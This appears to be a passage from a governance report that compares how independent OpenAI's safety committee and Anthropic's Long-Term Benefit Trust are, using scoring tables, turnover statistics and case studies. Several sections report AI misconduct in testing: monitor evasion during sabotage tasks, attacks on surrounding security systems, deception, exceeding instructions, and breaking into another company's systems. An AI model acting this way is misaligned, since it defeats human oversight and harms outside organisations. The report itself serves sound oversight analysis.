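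The table shows the SSC's scores on the coding sheet and repeats the Trust's for comparison. Both columns measure independence from management, which for Anthropic includes the founders. The Foundation's board counts as separate from management because Altman is the only employee on it.

| Feature | The SSC's terms | SSC | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Presumably the Foundation's board, including Altman | 0.5 to 1 | 1 |
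| Terms | Unpublished | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Removal | Presumably the Foundation's board; grounds unpublished | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Interests | Conflict policy promised; details unpublished | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Scope | Releases; training and internal use less clear | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Force | Can halt a release | 1 | 0.5 |
| Information | Chair sees board papers; Foundation has wider access | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
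| Resources | PBC must supply what the Foundation's board finds reasonable | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Amendment | Foundation's board, with notice to California | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Enforcement | Attorneys general; the SSC's own rights unclear | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Publication | Memorandum public, key documents not | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |

The SSC averages between 0.75 and 1 for power, compared with 0.25 to 0.5 for the Trust. The SSC's other nine features average between 0.39 and 0.83, but the cap for removal and amendment lowers the top of that range to 0.5, which is also the Trust's more likely score. When independence is measured from investors, the only SSC score that changes is appointment, which becomes a definite 1 because investors have no published role in choosing the committee's members.

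The two bodies would be useful in different emergencies. If Anthropic's managers planned to release a dangerous model within days, the Trust might not be able to change the board in time, whereas at OpenAI the SSC could refuse permission for the release. But if managers spent a year submitting unsafe models and withholding test results, the SSC would have to keep objecting or persuade the Foundation's board to act. The Trust could start electing directors who would replace the chief executive, although its control over the fourth seat is weaker.

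The SSC's independence score depends heavily on treating the Foundation's board as an outsider. If we instead measure independence from the PBC's board, the overlap between the two boards matters. Members of the PBC's board hold nine of the 11 seats on the Foundation's board, so they can decide who sits on the SSC. If they can also remove SSC members at will, as a board usually can with its own committees, removal scores 0 and the cap reduces the whole independence score to 0. The Trust does better on this test because its trustees choose their own successors and only have to consult Anthropic's directors. OpenAI could raise the SSC's score to as much as 0.5, without giving the committee new powers, by filling most of the Foundation's board with people who do not also sit on the PBC's.

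## What turnover and appointments show about the two bodies

Five of the nine people who have served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have left it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) appears to have lost nobody since September 2024, when OpenAI took its own executives off the committee. By turnover, a measure that economists apply to central banks, the SSC looks more independent. But the numbers are very small, and they don't show why people left, where they went or how long their seats stayed empty.

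### Who has served

The table runs to 5 December 2026. Where only the month of a departure is public, it assumes the 15th.

| Member | Joined | Left | Years served | Stated reason for leaving | Post afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | | | | | |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Sept 2023 | | 3.21 | | |
| Jason Matheny | Sept 2023 | Dec 2023 | 0.24 | Possible conflicts with RAND's policy work | Stayed at RAND |
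| Paul Christiano | Sept 2023 | Apr 2024 | 0.57 | New government job | US AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | Sept 2023 | Jan 2026 | 2.34 | Term concluded | Stayed at Evidence Action |
| Zach Robinson | Sept 2023 | Jan 2026 | 2.34 | Term concluded | Stayed at the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 | | 1.50 | | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Jan 2026 | Aug 2026 | 0.53 | New job at Anthropic | Chief global affairs officer |
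| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 | | 0.41 | | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Oct 2026 | | 0.12 | | |
| **SSC** | | | | | |
| Zico Kolter (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman | Sept 2024, as an independent committee | None known | 2.22 each | | |
| Paul Christiano | Sept 2026 | | 0.24 | | |
| Sam Altman, Bret Taylor and five employees | May 2024 | By Sept 2024 | Not counted | Committee reorganised | Various |

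Anthropic named the founding trustees when it announced the Trust. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, dates that announcement to 19 September 2023, and its entry on Fontaine dates his appointment to 7 June 2025. Reuters reported Bernanke's appointment on 9 July 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Stein-Perlman quoted Anthropic's reasons for the first two departures in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic (2026) announced the next two departures when it introduced Cuéllar.

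The SSC's count of zero departures is less certain. When the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano was joining the committee, it named Kolter as chair but did not list the other members. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman appear to still be on the Foundation's board, which grew from eight directors to 11 by adding three people, but any of them could have left the committee while remaining a director.

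### Two rates from very few departures

Turnover on a body with several members is the number of departures divided by seat-years, where one seat-year is one seat observed for one year. Nobody can leave an empty seat, so it makes sense to count only the time when someone held each one. For the Trust this comes to 11.3 seat-years:

Trust turnover = 5 / 11.3 = 0.44 a year

Counting all five seats since September 2023, filled or not, gives 16.1 seat-years and a rate of 0.31. This rate and the rate for filled seats alone both exceed the threshold of 0.2 to 0.25 that Cukierman and colleagues proposed for central banks. But the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the data, runs from 0.14 to 1.04 for filled seats and from 0.10 to 0.73 for all seats. Even a body with a true rate of 0.25 would lose five or more members in 11.3 seat-years about 15 per cent of the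 time.

The SSC has had no publicly known departures in 9.1 seat-years. If members leave at random at a rate of r a year, the chance of seeing no departures is e^(−9.1r). It falls to 5 per cent when r is about 3/9.1, or 0.33 (the "rule of three"), so higher rates would be hard to reconcile with the record. A two-sided interval like the Trust's would extend to 0.40. The SSC's true rate could therefore also lie above the threshold.

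If both bodies had the same true turnover rate, each departure would have an 11.3/20.4 chance of happening at the Trust, because the Trust accounts for that share of the seat-years. The chance that all five would happen there is (11.3/20.4)⁵, or about 5 per cent. Bahl and Robinson left together, so their departures were hardly separate events, and treating them as one raises the chance to 9 per cent. If we instead count all five departures but include empty places in the seat-years, the chance is 11 per cent. The Trust probably has higher turnover than the SSC, but these data can't establish it.

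The SSC's turnover rate also depends on when the count begins. Seven of the nine people OpenAI appointed to the committee in May 2024, including Altman, had left it by mid-September. Counting those departures would raise the rate from zero to roughly 0.6 a year, higher than the Trust's, even though they made the committee more independent of management.

### Why the threshold does not carry over

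The central bank threshold was based on the electoral cycle. Anthropic has no elections, and Dario and Daniela Amodei have been its chief executive and president for as long as the Trust has existed, so no trustee could have outlasted them.

Trustees also serve one-year terms. If every trustee left after one full term, turnover would be 1.0 a year, four times the upper threshold, even if everyone followed the rules and nobody pressured them.

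Losing a trustee is less serious than losing a central bank governor, because the Trust has several members and those who remain choose the successor. A government replacing a governor may choose a friendlier one. For a body like the Trust, a more useful measure is how long it takes to replace a majority, and whether the same people remain throughout. Four of the five founding trustees left over 28 months, and only Shah, the chair, has been there for every choice of a new trustee or director. Much of the Trust's experience therefore rests with Shah, whose term comes up for renewal each year.

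### Conflict, rotation or pressure

Two of the trustees left because of conflicts of interest. Matheny runs RAND, a research organisation that advises governments, and stepped down from the Trust after about three months to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests companies' models, a job that would have been hard to combine with helping to oversee one of those companies. Both departures raise the Trust's turnover, but they probably protected its independence and that of the two men's employers.

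The departures of Bahl and Robinson look most like ordinary rotation. Anthropic said they had "concluded their terms", and both praised the company's leadership as they left, though this is weak evidence either way because people leaving a board rarely criticise it in the press release. The dates are slightly odd, since one-year terms that began in September 2023 would not normally end in January 2026. The trustees may have extended the terms, or the terms may have begun later than the announcement. The two also left only weeks before the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board, which Anthropic did not mention. A coder looking for political departures would note the timing, but there is no public sign that anyone pushed them out.

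No departure is a clear case of pressure. Cuéllar's is the hardest to classify, because the company that the Trust oversees hired him.

### From trustee to executive

Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, joined the Trust on 21 January 2026. He was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and planned to leave in July to run two programmes at Stanford University. On 4 August, after 195 days as a trustee, he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and government relations. He reports to Daniela Amodei, according to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026).

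Trustees help choose the directors who supervise Anthropic's managers, so if trustees can hope for a senior job from those managers, they have a reason not to annoy them. The remaining trustees have now seen that the company hires from the Trust, so this concern applies even if Cuéllar did nothing wrong. While he was a trustee, the Trust appointed a director and another trustee, and it left a second director's seat empty for more than two months. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Dastin's report says when the talks about the job began, or whether he then withdrew from the Trust's decisions.

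The hire also has an innocent explanation. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Trump administration and told Dastin that it wanted a consensus builder. Cuéllar was well qualified, having worked in three presidential administrations and co-led California's working group on advanced AI, and he was changing jobs that summer anyway. He also gave up his place on the Trust, and Anthropic said the Trust would choose his successor under its normal process. If management had wanted a friendly trustee, it would have made little sense to hire him, because he then lost his vote on the Trust.

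The innocent explanation seems more likely in his case, but other trustees still have the incentive. Requiring trustees to wait a year or two before working for Anthropic would remove much of it. No such rule seems to have applied here, because Anthropic still listed Cuéllar as a trustee when it announced Bernanke's appointment on 9 July, only 26 days before Cuéllar's new job became public. On the coding sheet, his move therefore points to 0.5 for the Trust's rules on interests, the bottom of the earlier range, unless the trustees waived a rule for him. This lowers the upper end of the Trust's average range for independence from management from 0.78 to 0.72. It does not affect the overall score, which the amendment rule already caps at 0.5.

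### Empty places on the Trust

The Trust has not had all five trustees since Matheny left in December 2023. Overall, its seats have been empty about 30 per cent of the time. The trustees took about 18 months to appoint anyone after Matheny's departure, and 14 months after Christiano's. A turnover rate based on filled seats leaves out these gaps, and one based on all seats looks lower because of them.

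For more than half of its existence, the Trust has had only three members, so any two could form a majority. It had three members from April 2024 to June 2025, January to July 2026, and August to October 2026. A group this small is easier to persuade than a larger one, and each absence matters more.

Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, wondered in 2026 whether investors had used their supermajority to shrink the Trust. This now looks unlikely. In July, the Chinese journalist 杨 reported in *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益* that Anthropic intended to add one more trustee to the four then serving. In October, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs had filled one of two open seats and that the other was Cuéllar's. The trustees seem to be slow to find replacements. They may be choosy, or suitable people with no financial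 interest in AI may be scarce, but the delays weaken the Trust whatever the reason.

### Empty seats on Anthropic's board

In 2023, Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the company's board within four years, and it met that deadline more than a year early. On 14 April 2026, when the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the company said that Trust-appointed directors had become a majority. According to Zinner, the Trust had gained the right to four of the seven seats about two months earlier, so it filled the last one fairly quickly. Delays in filling the earlier seats are harder to measure because the Trust gained its rights to them in stages. Its known appointments before 2026 were Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix.

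The Trust's majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps left the board on 22 May 2026, leaving three Trust directors out of six. Loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty on 7 October, 138 days later. The Trust may have filled it before Anthropic's shares began trading in November, but Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists no new director between 26 October and 10 November.

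With six directors, a vote could end three to three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly had the power to break ties. If the Trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had not, he could have decided the matter. He could not have broken a tie in which he had a conflict of interest, such as a vote on his own dismissal, but a tied motion normally fails, so he would have kept his job anyway. There is no public record of a tied vote during these months. The Trust could have removed Amodei's advantage by appointing a seventh director, but it did not do so for at least four and a half months.

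The identity of the Trust's fourth director in April is also in doubt. Loops concluded by elimination that it was Chris Liddell, who joined the board on 13 February 2026. Kingston noticed that Anthropic's announcement about Liddell, unlike those about Kreps and Hastings, didn't mention the Trust. After a suggestion from Stein-Perlman, Kingston thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei. If Kingston was right, the Trust's majority included the company's president, and only three of its four directors came from outside management. Loops's account is simpler and puts both Amodeis in seats that common shareholders elect. Anthropic could have avoided the confusion by saying who had appointed each director.

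OpenAI has no comparable record of empty seats, because it has not published how many members the SSC should have. But it took more than ten months after its restructuring to appoint the second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board.

### Who replaced whom

Christiano, who has spent much of his career on AI alignment, has served on both bodies. He left the Trust in 2024, and it has not replaced him with another alignment specialist. Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Bernanke is an economist who chaired the Federal Reserve, and Stubbs is an astrophysicist. Anthropic's listing documents still describe trustees as having expertise in AI safety, among other fields. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

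This criticizes the Trust's knowledge more than its independence, and its members aren't necessarily complacent about the danger. Kingston points out that Bernanke endorsed a book arguing that whoever builds superhuman AI will probably kill everyone. But trustees who can't judge a technical argument may have to rely on the company's staff to explain it, which gives those staff some influence over the result.

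By contrast, OpenAI appointed Christiano to the SSC even though he has said publicly that the industry, including OpenAI, isn't on track to control AI safely. A company that wanted an obedient committee would be unlikely to choose him. But OpenAI had promised two state attorneys general that it would appoint a second director from outside the PBC's board, and the deadline was seven weeks away. His appointment is therefore weaker evidence of OpenAI's own preferences than it would be if nobody had required one.

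Anthropic's founders seem closely involved when the trustees choose new members. In Anthropic's announcement of his appointment, Fontaine mentioned his conversations with both Amodeis. One of the Amodeis also publicly welcomed each of the four new trustees. We would expect the same statements if the trustees chose freely and the founders happened to approve. An appointment over the founders' objections would be much better evidence of independence, but there is no known example.

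### Business ties

Anthropic bars trustees from holding its stock and says it pays them only for their time and service. The pay rule is sensible, but it would help to know how much they receive and who sets the amount. Bernanke will also contribute to the company's economic research. This could teach him a good deal about Anthropic, but he will be collaborating with people he is supposed to oversee.

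OpenAI's directors have more visible ties. Not For Private Gain found that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both of OpenAI's boards in 2026, run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. Neither is known to be on the SSC, but both belong to the board that presumably chooses its members. D'Angelo, a member of the SSC, was chief executive of Quora when the committee became independent in 2024, and Quora's Poe service sold access to OpenAI's models. A director whose company is a customer may have good reason to want safe products, but one who has built a business on OpenAI's models also has a reason to want the next model soon.

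Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021, long enough ago to pass the stock exchanges' three-year test for former employees. His post as a government adviser also creates a conflict. The recusals the OpenAI Foundation announced protect the government's work from his role at OpenAI, but they also limit how much he can help with testing models.

Anthropic's directors may have similar ties to customers. Narasimhan is chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and *Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints Vas Narasimhan to Board of Directors* presents health care as one of the most promising uses of AI. If Novartis buys Claude on a large scale, he is in much the same position as Vélez and Vince.

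Nasdaq's independence rules would rarely disqualify a customer of this kind, because the limit on payments from a director's company rises with the recipient's revenue. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that pace, the limit of 5 per cent of a year's revenue is about $3.4 billion, so a director's company could spend $3 billion a year on Claude without the director automatically losing independent status.

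## What the use of power, information and staff shows

Appointments and business ties show who might influence a member. To learn whether anyone does, we have to look at how the two bodies use their powers, what they know and who works for them.

### When a body never objects

A safety body that has never objected to a release may be captured, may agree with management, or may be so effective that managers fix or withdraw unsafe models before submitting them. We can calculate how much a record without objections should change our view of the body's independence.

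Suppose an independent body would object to 10 per cent of releases and a captured body to 2 per cent, since a captured body might want to appear independent. If the decisions don't affect one another, the chance of ten releases without an objection is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, for the independent body and 0.98¹⁰, or 0.82, for the captured one. Ten releases without an objection therefore favour capture by only 2.3 to 1. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should now be about 70 per cent confident that the body is captured. Each further release without an objection multiplies the odds by about 1.09, so it would take another 26 to reach 20 to 1.

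A body's silence is even less informative when managers are cautious. If they submit only models that they have made fairly safe, an independent body might object to 3 per cent of releases. The probability of ten releases without an objection would then be 0.74, and that record would favour capture by only 1.1 to 1. If managers anticipated the body's objections well enough to reduce the rate to 2 per cent, its record would be no different from a captured body's.

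### Cheap and costly objections

With the original rates, a single objection is five times as likely if the body is independent as if it is captured. But a captured body will avoid the objections its principal would mind most, so those objections are stronger evidence of independence.

Suppose half of the independent body's objections would be costly to the company, for example by making it miss a launch date just as a rival was about to release. The independent body would then make costly objections to 5 per cent of releases and low-cost ones to another 5 per cent. The captured body would make low-cost objections to 1.8 per cent of releases and costly ones to 0.2 per cent. A low-cost objection now favours independence by 2.8 to 1, and a costly one by 25 to 1. These rates are invented, but a costly objection will be stronger evidence of independence whenever captured members prefer objections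 that management doesn't mind.

Even a costly delay tells us little if management wanted it too.

### Two delays at OpenAI

The best evidence that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) uses its power comes from its chair, Zico Kolter. In May 2026 he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that its requests for more information before a final review had also delayed models on many other occasions. According to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the trial transcript, Kolter said nobody pushed back when the committee used its authority.

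The public does not know which models the SSC delayed, for how long, why, or how much the delays hurt the company. A two-month delay to a flagship model would hurt it far more than a week's delay to a minor product. It is also unclear whether the requests came before or after the October 2025 restructuring, which put the committee's right to halt releases into an agreement with California.

The strength of this evidence also depends on how many models the committee has reviewed, and there appears to be no published count. With the rates from the example, two objections in 20 reviews would favour independence by 5.4 to 1. Two in 40 would favour neither explanation, because the 38 reviews without an objection would offset the two objections.

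The absence of pushback is ambiguous. Managers may have accepted the committee's authority even though they wanted to release, which would be encouraging. But they may have wanted more time anyway, or the delays may have been too short to argue about. The testimony would be stronger evidence if Kolter had described a dispute that the committee won. He spoke under oath, so he probably did not invent the delays, but as chair he has an interest in presenting his committee as effective.

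OpenAI has named one model whose safety assessment the SSC reviewed, the reasoning model o1. This is little evidence about the present committee, because OpenAI released the first version of o1 a few days before announcing that the committee would become independent.

### What the committee did about Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, was a harder test. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

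OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. The company also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident in July, and held back a large training run until 28 August. The announcement presents these as the company's decisions. Neither it nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary released with the model, mentions the SSC.

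CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the SSC had the final say on releasing Astra. The committee presumably approved the release, or at least chose not to stop it. The report adds that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents and that OpenAI had not answered the media's questions about his position. There seems to be no public account of whether the committee asked for a delay, set conditions or disagreed with managers.

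It had possible grounds for an objection. OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but as Not For Private Gain pointed out, it gave Astra that rating without doing so. The company was thus choosing safeguards for its most dangerous model as it went along. Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

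Some evidence also favoured Astra. OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of trials, while Astra never did. An independent committee could reasonably have approved Astra on this evidence, but a captured one would have approved it too, so the release is only weak evidence about the committee's independence.

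### The model that OpenAI held back

Twenty-five days after releasing Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without asking for direction.

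Shelving a model weeks before its launch is expensive. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it, so it would be hard to dismiss as a publicity exercise. But a manager gave the explanation, and it is unclear who made the decision. If Jain's team did, it is evidence that OpenAI's managers were being cautious. If the SSC ordered it against the managers' wishes, it would be the best evidence so far of either safety body's independence. Managers may also have shelved the model because they expected the SSC to refuse it, in which case the SSC influenced the decision without formally objecting.

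Paul Christiano had joined the SSC 19 days earlier, but the timing alone doesn't show that he had anything to do with it. His presence may make the committee's later decisions easier to interpret, because he published his views beforehand. In a footnote to his statement on joining, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He also wrote that developers could reduce the risk by slowing down when necessary. If the SSC approves several powerful models in a row without asking for changes, outsiders will have reason to ask whether he changed his mind, lost the votes or kept quiet.

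### Changes to the rules

A safety committee can also lose influence when a company changes its rules between releases. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The older policy commits OpenAI to working with outsiders on tests and covers models used inside the company, while the newer one says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input and mostly covers released models. OpenAI can face penalties under California's law for breaking the newer policy.

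The Preparedness Framework remained in force, so the company could argue that it had only added a legal minimum. Even so, a committee that approves the criteria for launching models would be expected to have a view on the new policy. A record that the SSC approved the policy, opposed it or never saw it would be useful evidence, but no such record appears to be public.

### The Trust's record

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appears to have had no documented disagreement with the company's management. The Trust's known actions are its appointments of trustees and directors, and no appointment is known to have gone against the founders' wishes.

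Silence from the Trust is even less informative than silence from the SSC, because the Trust has no vote on releases. It would instead object by removing a director or electing someone whom management opposed, and it gained the right to elect a majority of the board only in February 2026. Suppose an independent Trust would take such a step once every five years on average, and a captured one never would. Ten months without such a step would then be only 1.2 times as likely if the Trust were captured as if it were independent. The trustees may also have changed managers' minds in private, which outsiders couldn't see.

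On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic's shares had begun trading only 11 days earlier, so the delay looks costly.

Although the Trust's purpose is to encourage this kind of caution, the delay is evidence about the Trust only if the Trust caused it. For example, its directors might have insisted on a delay that Amodei opposed, or he might have expected them to replace him if he went ahead. If he delayed because he thought it right, he would probably have done the same with an independent Trust, a captured one or none at all. Without evidence that the Trust caused it, the delay makes the Trust harder to assess, because trustees who oversee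 cautious managers have less reason to object.

### What the overseers knew

OpenAI had warning signs weeks before models it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's technical report, describes an alert about suspicious activity on 27 June. On-call staff investigated and decided the test did not need to stop. According to Not For Private Gain, one team had noticed unexpected behaviour as early as May.

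When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident, it announced that the SSC would oversee its review. The company also said it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls, which were slowing research. OpenAI did not say at the time whether the committee had heard about the earlier warnings, and Not For Private Gain reported in September that the public still didn't know.

If the SSC had not heard the warnings, on-call staff may never have passed them upward, in which case senior managers knew no more than the committee did. This would be a serious failure of reporting, but not evidence that anyone was controlling the committee. If managers knew of the warnings and withheld them from the committee, they decided what it could act on, whatever its formal powers. If the committee did know, it may have misjudged the danger, as the on-call staff did, or been unwilling to interrupt the company's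 work.

The briefings after the incident are weak evidence that OpenAI's safety committee has good access to information, because excluding the committee would have been embarrassing once Hugging Face had made the incident public. A briefing in May or June, when nobody outside was watching, would have been much stronger evidence.

The same question applies to Anthropic. Not For Private Gain notes that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. It attributes this to a configuration mistake involving an outside vendor and considers OpenAI's incident more serious. Anthropic published an account of its investigation on 30 July. It is unclear whether the trustees heard about the problem before then.

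### Whose staff?

The SSC's members are part-time directors, so they depend on other people to run tests and read the results. Kolter testified at the trial that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to *The Verge* (Lopatto and Field, 2026). They include teams for evaluations, preparedness, alignment, the rules for models' behaviour, and investigations. All of them work for the company that the committee oversees.

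Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation had any staff of its own for overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, about five months after the restructuring, and still had no chief executive in September. Its known hires work mainly on grants and general operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, was asked in court whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research. He said the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

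Taylor was answering a question about research, and a committee can oversee safety research without doing any itself. But the SSC needs people who can repeat a test or examine the raw results without worrying about what the company's managers will think. OpenAI has promised the Foundation the staff it reasonably needs, so the lack of visible oversight staff suggests the Foundation has asked for few or none, though it may have arrangements it hasn't announced.

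Managers can also reorganise the teams the committee relies on. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Two months before the reported change, Kolter told the court that this team dealt with the Preparedness Framework and that other teams had taken over some of the research of two earlier safety groups that OpenAI had dissolved. Whatever happened to the team, it would be useful to know whether anyone consulted the SSC, because a committee with real influence over its sources of information would expect a say before managers reorganised them.

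Outside evaluators could make up for some of the missing staff. Sam Altman said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme that followed appears much more restrictive, according to Huo (2026) in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

Less is known about the Trust's staff. The Trust can ask Anthropic for resources, but it is unclear whether it has done so or whether anyone works only for the trustees.

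### Three dismissals

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

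The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

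Either account could be true, given the public evidence. A company whose models can attack well-protected systems has legitimate secrets, and an employee who cares about safety can still break a reasonable rule. But a company can also use a confidentiality rule to punish someone for unwelcome disclosures. Knowing what information was involved and whether OpenAI had treated similar breaches the same way would help determine which account is right.

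The dismissals may affect the SSC even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who aren't sure what their colleagues did wrong may leave a worrying result out of a report, or clear it with a manager first. The committee would then receive less information, even though its formal rights were unchanged. The effect would be smaller if staff knew which rule the researchers had broken and could speak to the SSC without going through managers. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the committee examined the dismissals. The dismissals raise doubts about the independence of the committee's information, though they are little evidence about the independence of its members.

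### A board that used its power

The clearest test of a safety body's power so far took place at OpenAI in November 2023, before the SSC existed. The nonprofit's board, which then controlled the whole company, removed Altman as chief executive. Few people doubted that it had the legal right.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, testified that he had been thinking about problems with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. According to Lopatto (2026), another director, Helen Toner, testified that the cause was a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, not any single act. Toner had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, which didn't surprise her because she was used to the board not being well informed.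 She had come to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

Altman was back within five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, had offered them jobs. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on and later joined the SSC. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in 2024 that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. But an independent board can make a bad decision, so the speed of its defeat is informative even if it was wrong to remove him.

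### What an index would have missed

We can score the 2023 board roughly on the coding sheet for safety bodies, treating management as the principal. The board would get full marks for both measures of power, because it oversaw everything the company did and could block any decision or replace the chief executive. It would also score well on four of the nine independence features. It could see any record it asked for, nobody could change its bylaws without its consent, and both the directors and the state could go to court. It also chose its own members, but because half of the six directors were executives, its appointment score would be between 0.5 and 1.

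Removal, financial interests, resources and publication would each get about 0.5, and terms could get anything from 0 to 1. The average would therefore be between 0.61 and 0.78, but the cap for removal reduces it to 0.5, the most that either the Trust or the SSC is likely to score today. A legal index would have rated the 2023 board as powerful and at least as independent as its successors.

The index would have been right about the board's legal powers, since the board did remove Altman. It would have missed the ability of employees and Microsoft to make the decision too damaging to sustain, because the coding sheet has no question about who would leave if the body used its power. Some measures of practice would have done better. Toner's account suggests that the board had been poorly informed for at least a year, a sign of weakness that outsiders didn't know about at the time.

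Cameron's argument about bright lines helps to explain the defeat, because the directors could point to a pattern of behaviour but not to a single act that crossed a clear line. They also gave employees very little explanation. A board that dismissed a chief executive for hiding a failed safety test, and published the test, might have kept the staff's support, so one defeat does not show that such a board would always lose.

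The crisis suggests that some powers are harder to use than others. A request to delay one model threatens nobody's job and leaves the company intact, so management can accept it quietly. Replacing a company's leaders forces everyone to take sides. The Trust can act against managers only through the directors it elects, so it might have to win a confrontation like the one OpenAI's board lost. Employees could support either side.

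### Ranking the signs

When he joined the SSC, Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Some behaviour is easier to stage than other behaviour. This ranking runs from the signs of independence that are hardest to fake to those that are easiest, and the order is a judgement that no one has tested:

1. The body wins a serious dispute with management, outsiders can confirm what each side wanted, and its members keep their seats and powers afterwards. A company can't stage this without paying the cost of losing. Neither body has a known example.
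2. Over many releases, worse test results lead to longer delays or tighter restrictions. To fake this pattern, a company would have to hold back models it wanted to release or deceive everyone who could check the tests.
3. The body's own staff find a problem that managers had missed or played down, and the company fixes it. Managers could leave an easy problem for them to find, but couldn't control what else they found.
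4. Dated records show that the body learned of serious warnings before the public did. A company could fake good access by sending it hundreds of reports and burying the important one.
5. Employees who bring the body bad news keep their jobs and continue to be promoted. A company could protect a few well-known critics while quietly holding back others.
6. A member testifies that the body has objected, without saying to what or at what cost. Lying under oath is risky, but a truthful witness could describe trivial and serious objections in the same words. Kolter's two delays belong here until more details come out.
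7. The company announces that it has delayed or withheld a model. The sacrifice may be real, but managers may have made the decision without the safety body.
8. The company says that its safety body is independent, or that it briefs the body regularly. It can say this at almost no cost.
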